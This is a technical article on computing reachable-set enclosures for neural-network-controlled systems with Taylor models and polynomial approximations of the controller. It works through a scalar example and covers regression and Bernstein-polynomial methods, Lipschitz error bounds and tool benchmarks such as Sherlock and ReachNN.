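# Polynomial and Taylor-model enclosures of neural network controllers for reachability analysis

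## The control loop, reachable sets and Taylor models

Reachability analysis computes the states that a dynamical system can reach from a given set of starting states. It is a form of formal verification, which proves properties of a system mathematically instead of testing for them. Its most common use is to prove safety, since a system is safe from every starting state in the set if none of the reachable states is unsafe. Researchers have studied the problem for decades for physical systems with conventional controllers. A harder version arose when engineers began to use neural networks as controllers.

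Neural networks are attractive controllers because training can produce one where nobody can write a good control law by hand. However, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that learned robot controllers are hard to interpret, generalise poorly to situations unlike their training, and can fail on adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly to provoke an error. Testing cannot cover every case, because each simulation follows one starting state and a set of starting states contains infinitely many. Sampling therefore cannot establish a statement such as "no trajectory from this set hits the obstacle", as Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out in *POLAR-Express*. Falsification, the organised search for a counterexample, can find bugs, but failing to find one does not prove that the controller is safe.

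One family of methods replaces the network with a polynomial and an interval that provably contains the polynomial's error, then propagates both through the equations of motion. Most of the underlying techniques were developed before they were applied to neural networks.

### The system and the question

A neural-network controlled system consists of a plant and a controller. The plant is the physical process, which obeys an ordinary differential equation x′ = f(x, u), where x is the vector of state variables (positions, speeds, angles) and u is the vector of control inputs. The controller is a feed-forward network κ, a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input z by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies an activation function σ to every component, giving the output σ(Wz + b). Common choices of σ are tanh, the sigmoid, and ReLU, which is max(0, z).

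The network and the plant interact only at discrete times. At the start of each control step of length δ, the network takes the state x(jδ) as input and computes the control input uⱼ = κ(x(jδ)). The plant then evolves by x′ = f(x, uⱼ), with uⱼ held constant until time (j+1)δ. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, represent this system as a tuple (X, U, F, κ, δ, X₀) of the state space, the control space, the dynamics, the network, the control step and the set of initial states. Wang and colleagues add one module before the network and another after it, because real controllers preprocess sensor data and clip outputs to what the actuator can deliver.

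The question makes sense only if each initial state leads to exactly one trajectory. A sufficient condition is that f be locally Lipschitz continuous in x, which means that around every point some constant bounds how fast f changes. Chen (2015), in *Reachability Analysis of Non-Linear Hybrid Systems Using Taylor Models*, gives an example without this property. The equation x′ = √(2|x|) has two solutions that pass through x = 0 at time 0, one that stays at zero and one that follows t²/2 for positive t.

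Under this condition, the system has a flowmap φ, a function that maps an initial state x₀ and a time t to the state φ(x₀, t). A state is reachable if it equals φ(x₀, t) for some x₀ in X₀ and some t ≥ 0. No algorithm can decide whether a state is reachable for every such system. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021) explain in *POLAR* that these loops can simulate a two-counter machine, an abstract computer that can run any program using only two whole-number registers. A general procedure for reachability would therefore also decide whether an arbitrary program ever reaches a given line, which no algorithm can do.

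The argument concerns unlimited time, whereas verification tools cover only a bounded horizon of K control steps. Exact reachable sets are still hard to compute, because the flowmap of a nonlinear plant seldom has a closed form. The tools therefore compute an enclosure, a set guaranteed to contain the reachable set. If the enclosure avoids the unsafe states, so does the reachable set. If the enclosure touches them, the cause may be a real trajectory or only slack in the computation. An enclosure that covers the entire state space is correct but useless for proving safety, so nearly all the effort goes into making enclosures tight.

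### The two-part loop

All the methods share one scheme. It starts from the initial set X₀ and repeats two computations for each control step j = 0, 1, …, K−1:

1. Enclose the controller: compute a set Uⱼ that contains κ(x) for every x in the current state set Xⱼ.
2. Enclose the plant: compute flowpipes, each of which contains all states during one short time segment, for the equations x′ = f(x, u), u′ = 0, starting from x in Xⱼ and u in Uⱼ. The last flowpipe, evaluated at the end of the control step, becomes Xⱼ₊₁.

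The equation u′ = 0 turns the constant control input into extra state variables, so a tool for differential equations can treat the control step like any other problem. Soundness follows by induction. If Xⱼ contains every true state at time jδ, then Uⱼ contains every control input the network can produce from those states, the flowpipes contain every trajectory that follows, and Xⱼ₊₁ contains every true state at time (j+1)δ.

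The controller gives each state x a single control input, κ(x). If the algorithm passes Xⱼ and Uⱼ to the plant computation as two separate sets, the computation must cover every pairing of a state in Xⱼ with an input in Uⱼ, and most of those pairs never occur. For a controller that pushes high states down and low states up, the computation must also cover the case where it does the reverse. The representation chosen for the sets determines how much of the relation between state and input is kept.

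### Intervals and Taylor models

The simplest representation is an interval for each variable. Interval arithmetic extends the usual operations to ranges, so that [a, b] + [c, d] = [a+c, b+d] and [a, b] − [c, d] = [a−d, b−c]. The result always contains the true range but is often much wider. Chen's example is x − x² for x in [−1, 1], whose exact range is [−2, 1/4]. Interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] − [0, 1] = [−2, 1]. Writing the function as x(1 − x) gives [−1, 1]·[0, 2] = [−2, 2], which is wider still. Both computations treat the two occurrences of x as if they could take different values. In *Taylor Model Based Verified Integration for the Volterra Equations*, Makino and Berz trace most of the overestimation in interval methods to this loss of functional dependency.

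Cutting the domain into smaller boxes reduces the error, which tends to zero as the boxes shrink. In higher dimensions, however, this takes too many boxes to be practical. Splitting each variable's range into ten parts gives a million boxes in a six-dimensional system.

Taylor models, which Makino and Berz developed, keep the dependency in a polynomial and leave only the rest to an interval. A Taylor model of a function f over a domain D is a pair (p, I) of a polynomial p and an interval I, the remainder, such that

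f(x) ∈ p(x) + I for every x in D.

Chen gives the example of a Taylor model for the exponential function on [−1, 1], with polynomial 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/24 and remainder [−0.02266, 0.02266]. The remainder comes from Lagrange's formula, which gives the error of this Taylor expansion as exp(ξ)·x⁵/5! for some ξ between 0 and x. Since exp(ξ) is at most e on this domain, the error is at most e/120 in absolute value.

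Papers differ on how strictly they define a Taylor model. Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan, in *Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems*, require p to match f in value and in all derivatives up to order k at the centre of the domain. Wang and colleagues drop this requirement and accept any polynomial approximation. The looser definition matters for neural networks because ReLU has no derivative at zero and so no Taylor expansion there.

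Adding two Taylor models is straightforward: the polynomials add and the remainders add,

(p, I) + (q, J) = (p + q, I + J).

For the product, take a value a in I and a value b in J and multiply out: (p + a)(q + b) = pq + a·q + b·p + ab. The polynomial pq has a higher degree than its factors. To keep degrees from growing without limit, the arithmetic fixes an order k, removes the terms rₖ of degree above k from pq, and moves a bound on them into the remainder. With B(·) for an interval that contains the range of a polynomial over D, the rule reads

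(p, I) · (q, J) = (pq − rₖ, I·B(q) + B(p)·J + I·J + B(rₖ)).

Truncating a product of Taylor models can widen its remainder. Take the product of (1 + x, [−0.1, 0.1]) and (1 − x, [−0.1, 0.1]) on [−1, 1]. Both polynomials range over [0, 2], so multiplying each by the other model's remainder contributes [−0.2, 0.2], and the product of the remainders, I·J, contributes [−0.01, 0.01]. At order 2 the result is (1 − x², [−0.41, 0.41]). At order 1 the term −x², which ranges over [−1, 0], moves into the remainder. The result is (1, [−1.41, 0.41]), an interval that no longer depends on x.

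Truncation limits the number of terms, which grows quickly with the degree. A polynomial of degree k in n variables can have as many as (n+k)!/(n!·k!) terms. For twelve variables at order 4 that is 1,820, and the computation has to handle such a polynomial for each state variable and each time segment. Implementations remove more terms. *Rigorous Function Calculi in Ariadne* (2023) describes how the verification library Ariadne moves terms with small coefficients into the remainder. The remainder also absorbs floating-point round-off errors, so the guarantee holds for the numbers the machine computes.

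Taylor models are worth the trouble because the remainder shrinks quickly with the domain. According to *Rigorous lower bounds for the domains of definition of extended generating functions* (2025), the remainder of an order-n Taylor model scales with the (n+1)-st power of the domain's size. Halving the domain therefore cuts a first-order remainder to about a quarter and a fourth-order one to about 1/32, while the width of an ordinary interval enclosure of the same function only halves.

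### From a differential equation to a flowpipe

Taylor model arithmetic handles functions that have a formula. The flowmap of a plant usually has no formula, so its Taylor model has to come from the differential equation. The construction that Chen and colleagues describe, which Chen implemented in the tool Flow\*, first finds the polynomial and then a valid remainder.

For the polynomial, it uses the Picard operator, which takes a candidate solution g(x₀, t) and returns

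P(g)(x₀, t) = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ f(g(x₀, s)) ds.

A function solves the differential equation from x₀ exactly when P maps it to itself. Chen and colleagues work through x′ = 1 + x² at order 4, starting from the constant guess g₀ = x₀ and discarding all terms of degree above 4 after each round:

- g₁ = x₀ + t + x₀²t
- g₂ = x₀ + t + x₀²t + x₀t² + t³/3
- g₃ = g₂, and the iteration stops.

The exact solution of this equation is tan(t + arctan x₀), and g₂ is its Taylor polynomial of order 4. Repeated time derivatives along the flow (Lie derivatives) give the same coefficients. The polynomial contains both the initial state x₀ and the time t, which makes it useful later.

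The algorithm guesses an interval I for the remainder, which it cannot compute directly because the solution is unknown. It then applies the Picard operator to the Taylor model (p, I) with Taylor-model arithmetic and obtains (p, J), with the same polynomial. If J lies inside I, the guess is valid, because the operator maps a convex, compact set of continuous functions into itself. By Schauder's fixed-point theorem, this set contains a function that the operator leaves unchanged, and that function is the solution.

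For x′ = 1 + x² with x₀ in [0, 0.5] and t in [0, 0.2], Chen and colleagues guess the remainder I = [−1, 1]. Besides the terms that p already accounts for, the integrand 1 + (p + I)² contains three sources of error: the discarded high-degree terms, within [0, 0.107]; the cross term 2pI, which they bound by [−2.96, 2.96]; and I², within [0, 1]. These sum to [−2.96, 4.067]. Integrating over at most 0.2 time units multiplies the sum by [0, 0.2], which gives J = [−0.6, 0.82] after outward rounding. J lies inside I, so both intervals are valid remainders, and further rounds shrink them more. Since p stays below 0.78 on this domain, the cross term could be bounded by ±1.56, but the looser bound only makes the result less accurate, and it remains valid.

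The refinement can be quick. For a two-dimensional system with a time step of 0.02, Chen starts from a guess of ±0.1 in both variables. One application of the operator reduces it to ±0.0023 and ±0.0060, and a second reduces it to a few ten-thousandths. The guess shrinks this fast because the time step is short, so integration multiplies every error by at most 0.02.

If J sticks out of I, the check fails, and the algorithm enlarges the guess and tries again. When the initial set or the time step is too large, there may be no guess that passes. The usual remedy is a shorter step, which can make the computation slow. In benchmarks by Chen and colleagues, their tool could analyse a twelve-variable model of blood-vessel growth only with time steps of 10⁻⁸, and it found no proper remainder for a model of a Watt governor. But it covered ten time units of a twelve-variable aircraft collision-avoidance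 model in 27 seconds.

The algorithm evaluates each segment's Taylor model at the end of the segment and uses the result as the initial set for the next one. In a control loop, this happens several times per control step before the network computes a new input.

### The wrapping effect

The remainder is an interval in each dimension, so in several dimensions it is an axis-aligned box, which often encloses a rotated set loosely. The slides *Introduction to Interval and Taylor Model Methods* (2016), from a Dagstuhl seminar, show the simplest case. Rotating the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] by 45 degrees puts it on its corner, and the smallest axis-aligned box around it is then [−√2, √2] × [−√2, √2], with twice the area. If each step starts from the previous box, the width grows by a factor of √2 every time. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times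 as wide. Rotation preserves size, so all of this growth comes from enclosing each rotated set in a box.

This is the wrapping effect, which affects any method that repeatedly converts its sets to boxes. Taylor models avoid most of it because the polynomial part represents the rotated square exactly (a rotation is linear) and only the remainder is wrapped in a box. Wrapping a small remainder a few times adds little error, but over many steps the remainder can grow until it dominates the polynomial part. Chen and colleagues identify this as a potential source of inaccuracy and counter it with a linear change of coordinates before each expansion. Other remedies are zonotopes, whose images under linear maps can be computed exactly, and symbolic remainders, which store the matrices applied to a remainder and evaluate the product only at the end.

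### Range enclosures and functional enclosures

Enclosures fall into two kinds. A range enclosure, such as an interval, is a set that contains all outputs but does not record which input produced which output. A functional enclosure, such as a Taylor model, is a function plus an error bound, which together contain the true output at every input. A Taylor model also gives a range enclosure if we bound its polynomial over the domain and add the remainder.

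Wang and colleagues sort the tools for neural-network controlled systems into range methods and functional methods. Range methods combine an existing analysis of the network's outputs with an existing reachability tool for the plant. They are quick to build, and their correctness follows from that of the two components. They often do well on simple problems, but their errors accumulate when the plant is nonlinear or the initial set is large. Functional methods approximate the flowmap of the whole loop as a function of the initial state and time. They are often more accurate, but their multivariate polynomials require a lot of computation.

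The division is not sharp. Polynomial zonotopes also contain polynomials, but Wang and colleagues class them as range enclosures because those polynomials use their own variables rather than the initial state and time. Much of the early evidence against the range approach came from combining it with plain interval arithmetic. Wang and colleagues note that newer output-range methods track how outputs depend on inputs through the network, which might narrow the gap between the two approaches.

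If a functional enclosure of the network expresses the control input as a polynomial in the current state, the state's Taylor model in the initial state x₀ must still be substituted into that polynomial. This substitution makes the state and the control input depend on the same variables, so that their errors and corrections can cancel.

### One loop worked by hand

A scalar example shows all of this with numbers small enough to check. The plant is x′ = u and the controller is u = −tanh(x), a network with a single neuron. The control step is 0.5 and the initial set is [0.4, 0.6]. Because u is constant during a step, the plant moves in a straight line and the state at the end is

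x₁ = x₀ − 0.5·tanh(x₀).

The plant adds no error here, so any looseness in the enclosure comes from how the method represents the controller and the state. The figures below are rounded to six decimals, whereas a rigorous implementation would round every endpoint outward.

**Exact sets.** The derivative of the map, 1 − 0.5·(1 − tanh²x), is at least 0.5, so the map is increasing and sends the endpoints of the set to the endpoints of its image.

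0.4 − 0.5 · 0.379949 = 0.210026

0.6 − 0.5 · 0.537050 = 0.331475

The width has gone from 0.2 to 0.1214. The next step repeats the computation from the new endpoints:

0.210026 − 0.5 · 0.206991 = 0.106530

0.331475 − 0.5 · 0.319846 = 0.171552

The width is now 0.0650. The controller pulls all states towards zero, and the higher ones harder, so the set contracts.

**Intervals.** The range of the controller over [0.4, 0.6] is [−0.537050, −0.379949], and this is exact. The state at the end of the step lies in

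[0.4, 0.6] + 0.5 · [−0.537050, −0.379949] = [0.131475, 0.410026],

which is 0.2786 wide. The upper end pairs the state 0.6 with the weak push that only the state 0.4 receives. Over the new interval the controller ranges over [−0.388494, −0.130723], and the second step gives

[0.131475, 0.410026] + 0.5 · [−0.388494, −0.130723] = [−0.062772, 0.344664],

with a width of 0.4074. A stable loop now looks unstable. The cause is a single sign. If d is the difference between the values of tanh at the two ends of the set, the true width changes from w to w − 0.5d and the interval width from w to w + 0.5d. A better treatment of the plant would not help. Even if the method keeps the state as an exact function of x₀ and encloses only the control input by an interval, the width after the first step is 0.2 + 0.0786, the same as before.

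**First-order Taylor model.** Write x₀ = 0.5 + s with s in [−0.1, 0.1]. The expansion of tanh around 0.5 needs its value, 0.462117, and its slope, 1 − 0.462117² = 0.786448. Lagrange's formula gives the error as −τ(1 − τ²)·s², where τ is the value of tanh at some unknown point of [0.4, 0.6]. The expression τ(1 − τ²) increases for τ below 0.577, so its largest value here is the one at τ = 0.537050, which is 0.382153. Since s² is at most 0.01,

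tanh(0.5 + s) ∈ 0.462117 + 0.786448s + [−0.003822, 0].

Multiplying by −0.5 and adding the state 0.5 + s yields

x₁ ∈ 0.268941 + 0.606776s + [0, 0.001911].

The controller's correction has reduced the coefficient of s from 1 to 0.607. The model captures this correction because the state and the control input are now polynomials in the same variable s. The polynomial has width 0.2 · 0.606776 = 0.121355 and the remainder adds 0.001911, for a total width of 0.1233, compared with an exact width of 0.1214. The flowpipe for the whole control step is 0.5 + s − 0.462117t − 0.786448st + [0, 0.001911] for t in [0, 0.5]. Here "first-order" refers to s alone, since the st term has degree 2.

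In the second step the state ranges over [0.208264, 0.331530]. Let y = x₁ − 0.268941, so that y lies in [−0.060678, 0.062589]. Around 0.268941 the function tanh has the value 0.262640 and the slope 0.931020, and the same bound on the error gives

tanh(x₁) ∈ 0.262640 + 0.931020y + [−0.001125, 0].

Substituting y ∈ 0.606776s + [0, 0.001911] turns this into a Taylor model in s:

tanh(x₁) ∈ 0.262640 + 0.564921s + [−0.001125, 0.001780].

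Then x₂ = x₁ − 0.5·tanh(x₁), by the addition rule, satisfies

x₂ ∈ 0.137621 + 0.324316s + [−0.000890, 0.002474],

and the width is 0.064863 + 0.003364 = 0.0682.

| Width of the set | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.2 | 0.1214 | 0.0650 |
| First-order Taylor model | 0.2 | 0.1233 | 0.0682 |
| Intervals | 0.2 | 0.2786 | 0.4074 |

Some of the remaining slack is avoidable. The remainder [0, 0.001911] from the first step enters x₂ twice, through the state and through the control input. The controller corrects about half of that error, but the addition rule treats the two occurrences as independent and adds them up. Keeping them together would leave 1 − 0.5·0.931 = 0.534 of the old remainder and give a width of 0.0664. This is the same dependency problem as in x − x², now inside the remainder, and it adds 0.0018 to the width after two steps.

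## Fitting one polynomial to the whole network

The controller in the worked example had a single neuron, so its Taylor model took one line of calculus. Trained controllers have dozens or hundreds of neurons in several layers. The end-to-end approach ignores the layers and treats the network κ as a black box that can be evaluated at any point. It looks for a single Taylor model (p, I) of κ that holds on a box around the current states. The polynomial only has to be accurate on that box, which is usually small. Each control step gets a new box and a new polynomial.

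### Regression on samples

Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, extended Sherlock, a tool that finds the output range of a ReLU network by optimisation. They began with a failure of that tool. Their example is a benchmark called Tora, in which a motor drives a rotating mass:

x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −x₁ + 0.1·sin(x₃), x₃′ = x₄, x₄′ = u.

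The controller has three hidden layers with 300 neurons in total and acts once per time unit. The initial set is at most 0.01 wide in every dimension. When Dutta and colleagues passed Sherlock's output ranges to Flow\*, the overestimation grew so fast that the computation stopped after two control steps. With a polynomial instead of the range, it completed all 20. Sherlock's ranges are already tight, so better ranges would hardly have helped. The overestimation grows because, as in the scalar example, an interval loses the link between each state and its control input.

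Another option is to treat each linear region of the ReLU network as a separate mode of the system and switch modes at the boundaries. However, the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and each crossing requires intersecting a flowpipe with a hyperplane, which reduces precision.

Dutta and colleagues call their polynomial with its interval a rule. To find one, they sample points in the box, evaluate the network there, and fit a polynomial of a chosen degree by least squares. Plain least squares often produces large coefficients, which slow down the later error computation, so they add a penalty on the size of the coefficients (ridge regression). To keep the degree low, they fit in stages, starting with a linear model, then fitting a quadratic model to the error left by the linear one, and so on until the largest remaining error at the samples is within a tolerance.

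A good fit at the samples does not bound the error between them, so an optimisation step has to certify the error. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so a mixed-integer linear program, which optimises a linear objective over variables some of which must be whole numbers, can represent it exactly. The polynomial p is not linear, so the algorithm cuts the box into smaller boxes and replaces p on each with a linear function that stays within a tolerance ε of it. The solver then finds the largest and smallest difference between the network and this piecewise linear approximation, and widening that range by ε on both sides gives I. The pieces are used only for this check. The plant computation uses one polynomial plus an interval, although Huang and colleagues describe it as a piecewise polynomial.

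For Tora with a larger initial box, 0.1 wide in every dimension, the regression gives

p(x) = 0.62 + 1.01x₁ + 0.54x₂ − 0.69x₃ − 2.1x₄ + (ten quadratic terms),

with every quadratic coefficient below 0.001 in size. The certified error is 0.0178. The linear terms alone vary by 0.1 · (1.01 + 0.54 + 0.69 + 2.1) = 0.434 over the box, so an interval for the control input would have to be about 0.4 wide. The rule leaves an uncertainty only 0.036 wide, and the polynomial explains the rest. The 300 neurons act almost like a linear control law on this box.

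Dutta and colleagues tested the method on ten systems with two to four state variables and controllers with 56 to 500 neurons, using quadratic polynomials throughout. Nine took between 6.5 and 57.4 seconds for 20 to 100 control steps. The tenth, a model of a car, took 1,081 seconds, 98 per cent of it in Flow\*. For a controller with 500 neurons in two layers, Sherlock's error computation took 93 per cent of the time. Directly combining Sherlock's ranges with Flow\* worked on none of the ten systems. The method also handled a 17-variable quadrotor, but only from an initial box at most 0.01 wide.

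Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that when the initial set is large, the polynomial must have either a large error or a high degree. They also found that the overestimation can explode when trajectories spread apart before they converge. The solver also needs a piecewise linear network. They suggest that other activation functions could be linearised piece by piece, but they worked with ReLU.

### Bernstein polynomials

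Huang and colleagues built ReachNN to remove that restriction. Instead of fitting a polynomial, they write one down directly from the network's values on a regular grid. Take a function κ on the unit cube [0, 1]ⁿ and choose a degree dᵢ for each variable. The Bernstein polynomial of κ is

B(z) = Σ κ(k₁/d₁, …, kₙ/dₙ) · ∏ᵢ C(dᵢ, kᵢ) · zᵢ^kᵢ · (1 − zᵢ)^(dᵢ − kᵢ),

where the sum runs over all whole numbers kᵢ from 0 to dᵢ, and C(dᵢ, kᵢ) is the binomial coefficient.

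In each weight, the factor for variable i is the probability of getting exactly kᵢ heads in dᵢ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability zᵢ. The weights are therefore never negative and sum to one, so B(z) is a weighted average of the sampled values. When every dᵢ is large, the share of heads kᵢ/dᵢ is almost certainly close to zᵢ, so nearly all the weight falls on grid points near z. If κ is continuous, its values at those points are close to κ(z), so B(z) converges to κ(z) as the degrees grow.

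This argument uses only the continuity of κ. A feed-forward network is a chain of linear maps and activation functions, so it is continuous whenever its activation functions are, even if it mixes different kinds. The construction does not need to differentiate the network or locate where a ReLU switches. Bounding the error also requires a Lipschitz constant for the network, which exists for all the usual activation functions.

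The state box is rarely the unit cube, so the substitution zᵢ = (xᵢ − lᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ) maps a box with sides [lᵢ, uᵢ] onto the cube. The algorithm evaluates the network at the points with coordinates lᵢ + (kᵢ/dᵢ)(uᵢ − lᵢ). Because the substitution is linear, the result is a polynomial of the same degree in the original state variables.

A small network shows the construction at work. Let κ(x₁, x₂) = max(0, tanh(x₁ + x₂)), a tanh neuron followed by a ReLU neuron, on the box [0, 0.4] × [−0.2, 0.2]. With degree 1 in each variable, the grid consists of the four corners, where κ takes the values 0, 0.1974, 0.1974 and 0.5371. The polynomial is

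B = 0.1974·(z₁ + z₂) + 0.1423·z₁z₂, with z₁ = x₁/0.4 and z₂ = (x₂ + 0.2)/0.4.

The polynomial matches the network exactly at the corners. At the point (0.1, −0.1), where the ReLU switches on, the network gives 0 and the polynomial gives 0.108. A polynomial of degree 2 in each variable needs nine evaluations of the network and lowers the value at that point to 0.062.

The improvement is modest, and Bernstein polynomials usually converge slowly. Even for the smooth function z² on [0, 1], the Bernstein polynomial of degree d is z² + z(1 − z)/d, so halving the error requires doubling the degree. A least-squares quadratic would reproduce z² exactly. However, a Bernstein polynomial's value is an average of sampled values and stays within their range, so it does not oscillate between grid points as high-degree interpolating polynomials can. In practice, using smaller boxes improves accuracy more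 than raising the degree.

### The flowpipe as domain and as argument

The construction needs a box, but the states at the start of a control step form a Taylor model, whose shape can be curved or slanted. Huang and colleagues use its interval hull, an axis-aligned box around the whole set, as the domain of the polynomial. The corners of this box may contain no reachable states, but the polynomial has to fit the network there too, so a slanted set leads to a larger error bound than necessary.

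The box only defines the region where the approximation holds, so using one here does not bring back the wrapping effect. To obtain the control input, the algorithm substitutes the Taylor model of the state, not its box, into the polynomial. Dutta and colleagues do the same with their regression polynomial.

The scalar loop from the previous section shows the difference. After one step its state was x₁ ∈ 0.268941 + 0.606776s + [0, 0.001911], with s in [−0.1, 0.1], and the interval hull of this set is [0.208264, 0.331530]. The degree-1 Bernstein polynomial of tanh on the hull is the straight line through the two endpoint values, 0.205304 and 0.319895. Since tanh curves downwards here, it lies above the line, by at most 0.0011. Substituting the Taylor model of x₁ into the line gives

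tanh(x₁) ∈ 0.2617 + 0.5641s + [0, 0.0029].

The remainder is about as wide as the one from the Taylor expansion, and the result keeps its term in s. Substituting the hull instead would have given an interval 0.116 wide with no s in it.

### How many coefficients

The number of inputs is the only property of the network that affects how many coefficients a black-box polynomial has. A controller with ten layers needs no more coefficients than one with two, but adding state variables can greatly increase the number. A Bernstein polynomial has one coefficient for each grid point, (d₁ + 1)·(d₂ + 1)·…·(dₙ + 1) in all, and each requires one evaluation of the network. A regression polynomial of total degree k has fewer terms because it leaves out products such as x₁²x₂² when k is 2.

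| State variables | Regression, total degree 2 | Bernstein, degree 2 per variable | Bernstein, degree 3 per variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 16 |
| 4 | 15 | 81 | 256 |
| 6 | 28 | 729 | 4,096 |
| 12 | 91 | 531,441 | 16,777,216 |

Truncating at order 4 after the substitution also loses some of the accuracy that the grid provided, because some of the extra terms have a higher degree. With degree 2 in each of four variables, the Bernstein polynomial contains x₁²x₂²x₃²x₄², which has total degree 8. Huang and colleagues note that their method needs more computation as the number of network inputs grows.

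### ReachNN's experiments

Huang and colleagues first show a controller that the specialised tools of the time could not analyse because its two hidden layers of twenty neurons use both ReLU and tanh. Sherlock accepted only ReLU networks, and Verisig, which turns the network into additional differential equations, accepted only differentiable activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid. The plant is x₀′ = x₁, x₁′ = u·x₁² − x₀ with a control step of 0.2, and the task is to prove that every trajectory from [0.8, 0.9] × [0.5, 0.6] reaches the target [0, 0.2] × [0.05, 0.3]. Plain interval analysis can be applied to this network, but the computed sets diverge. ReachNN's Bernstein polynomials keep the sets tight enough to prove that the system reaches the target after 35 control steps.

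In later work on an improved tool, ReachNN\*, Huang and colleagues tested the same loop but also required the system to avoid the box [0.3, 0.8] × [−0.1, 0.4] on the way. The run ended inconclusively after 12,718 seconds because the computed flowpipes overlapped a forbidden or target region without lying inside it.

The main comparison covers six plants with two to four state variables, whose equations come from Sherlock's benchmarks. Each plant has four controllers, which use ReLU, the sigmoid, tanh, and a mixture of ReLU and tanh. Sherlock can serve as a comparison for the ReLU controllers and Verisig for the sigmoid and tanh ones. Neither handles the mixed controllers. For three of the plants, the verdicts and ReachNN's run times are as follows, with the control step in brackets:

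| Plant | ReLU | Sigmoid | Tanh | ReLU and tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes (35), 3,184 s | yes (35), 779 s | unknown (35), 543 s | yes (35), 589 s |
| 2 | yes (9), 128 s | yes (9), 280 s | unknown (7), 642 s | yes (7), 543 s |
| 6 | yes (10), 7,842 s | no (7), 32,499 s | no (7), 3,683 s | yes (10), 10,032 s |

ReachNN proved the property for all three mixed controllers in the table, but its generality made it slow. On plant 1 with the ReLU controller, it took 3,184 seconds, almost 80 times as long as the 41 seconds Sherlock took to get the same result. Part of the gap probably comes from the error precision for that run, which was set to 0.001, five times finer than for the other controllers on the plant.

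Accuracy was a problem too. ReachNN failed to verify any of the three tanh controllers in the table as first trained, and it verified two of them only after they were retrained. On plant 6, which has four state variables, ReachNN returned "no" at step 7 for the sigmoid and tanh controllers, while Huang and colleagues report that Verisig proved the property for both at step 10. Their results table does not define "no". If it meant a proof that the system misses its target, one of the two tools would be wrong, so ReachNN's enclosure more likely became too loose. The sigmoid run took nine hours to return this result.

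Most of that time went into bounding the error, which requires evaluating the network and the polynomial at a large number of sample points. When Huang and colleagues moved this step to a graphics processor, the nine-hour run took 77 seconds and the ReLU run on plant 1 took 26 seconds, but the result for plant 6 was still "no".

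## Bounding the error of a whole-network polynomial

Dutta and colleagues certify their regression polynomial with a solver that works only for piecewise linear networks. ReachNN needs an error bound that also covers other activation functions, so Huang and colleagues derive one from the network's Lipschitz constant. If |κ(x) − κ(y)| ≤ L·‖x − y‖ for all x and y in the box, where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length, then the network's value at one point bounds its values nearby.

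### A Lipschitz constant from the layers

In a layer σ(Wz + b), the matrix W stretches the difference between two inputs by at most its spectral norm ‖W‖, and the activation function then scales each component of that difference by at most its steepest slope. That slope is 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1 for tanh and ReLU, so a sigmoid layer has a Lipschitz constant of ‖W‖/4, and a tanh or ReLU layer has one of ‖W‖.

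These constants hold for every conceivable input, but the reachability computation only needs the current box. Huang and colleagues therefore carry the box through the network with interval analysis, which gives each neuron an interval [a, b] for the value Wz + b that it receives. The interval limits the slope:

- **Sigmoid.** The slope S(1 − S) peaks at 1/4 where the input is zero and falls on both sides. If [a, b] contains zero, the maximum stays at 1/4. Otherwise it is the slope at the endpoint nearer to zero, which for [1, 2] is 0.197.
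- **Tanh.** The slope 1 − tanh² behaves the same way, with a peak of 1. For [1, 2] the maximum is 0.420.
- **ReLU.** If b is negative, the neuron outputs zero on the whole box. The algorithm sets its row of W to zero and takes the norm of what remains.

For sigmoid and tanh layers, the layer's constant is the largest slope of any neuron times ‖W‖. The algorithm starts with L = 1, multiplies L by each layer's constant in turn, and passes each layer's output intervals to the next layer.

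The product is a valid upper bound but often a loose one. Suppose two ReLU layers have the weight matrices diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10), and all neurons are active. Each matrix has norm 10, so the algorithm returns 100, but the true constant is 1 because the matrices multiply to the identity. The bound is loose because the layers stretch different directions, and a norm contains no information about direction. The slopes loosen the bound in a similar way. If one tanh neuron is near zero, the algorithm uses slope 1 for the whole layer, even when all the other neurons are nearly saturated.

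Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, call the product of norms highly conservative and note that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every network. LipSDP finds a tighter bound by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, but the computation required grows steeply with the number of layers. Xu and Sivaranjani split this problem into one small problem per layer. ReachNN passes a single number to the next layer, whereas they pass a matrix, which retains information about direction. They also bound each neuron's range around the network's value at the centre of the region, and use that range to narrow the slope limits before moving to the next layer. The computation grows linearly with depth. For very small regions, the result comes close to the norm of the network's derivative at the centre,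 and no valid bound can be smaller than that norm.

A verifier needs a guaranteed upper bound on L, because if the estimate is slightly too low, everything derived from it loses its guarantee. *CLEVER*, a sampling method based on extreme-value statistics, often gives tight values, but *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) lists it among the methods without a formal certificate. LipMIP computes the exact constant of a ReLU network on a bounded region by mixed-integer programming, but it takes much more computation.

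### A bound that needs no samples

The coin-toss reading of Bernstein polynomials gives an error bound almost immediately. On the unit cube, B(z) is the average value of κ at the random grid point K/d, where Kⱼ counts the heads in dⱼ tosses of a coin with probability zⱼ. The error is therefore at most L times the average distance between K/d and z. That average distance is at most the square root of the average squared distance, which is the sum of the variances zⱼ(1 − zⱼ)/dⱼ. Since z(1 − z) never exceeds 1/4,

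|B(z) − κ(z)| ≤ (L/2) · √(1/d₁ + … + 1/dₘ)

for a network with m inputs. For equal degrees, the same estimate appears in *Approximation of functions with one-bit neural networks* (2021).

Stretching the unit cube to the state box multiplies the Lipschitz constant by at most the largest box width, so Huang and colleagues use

ε = (L/2) · √(1/d₁ + … + 1/dₘ) · maxⱼ (uⱼ − lⱼ).

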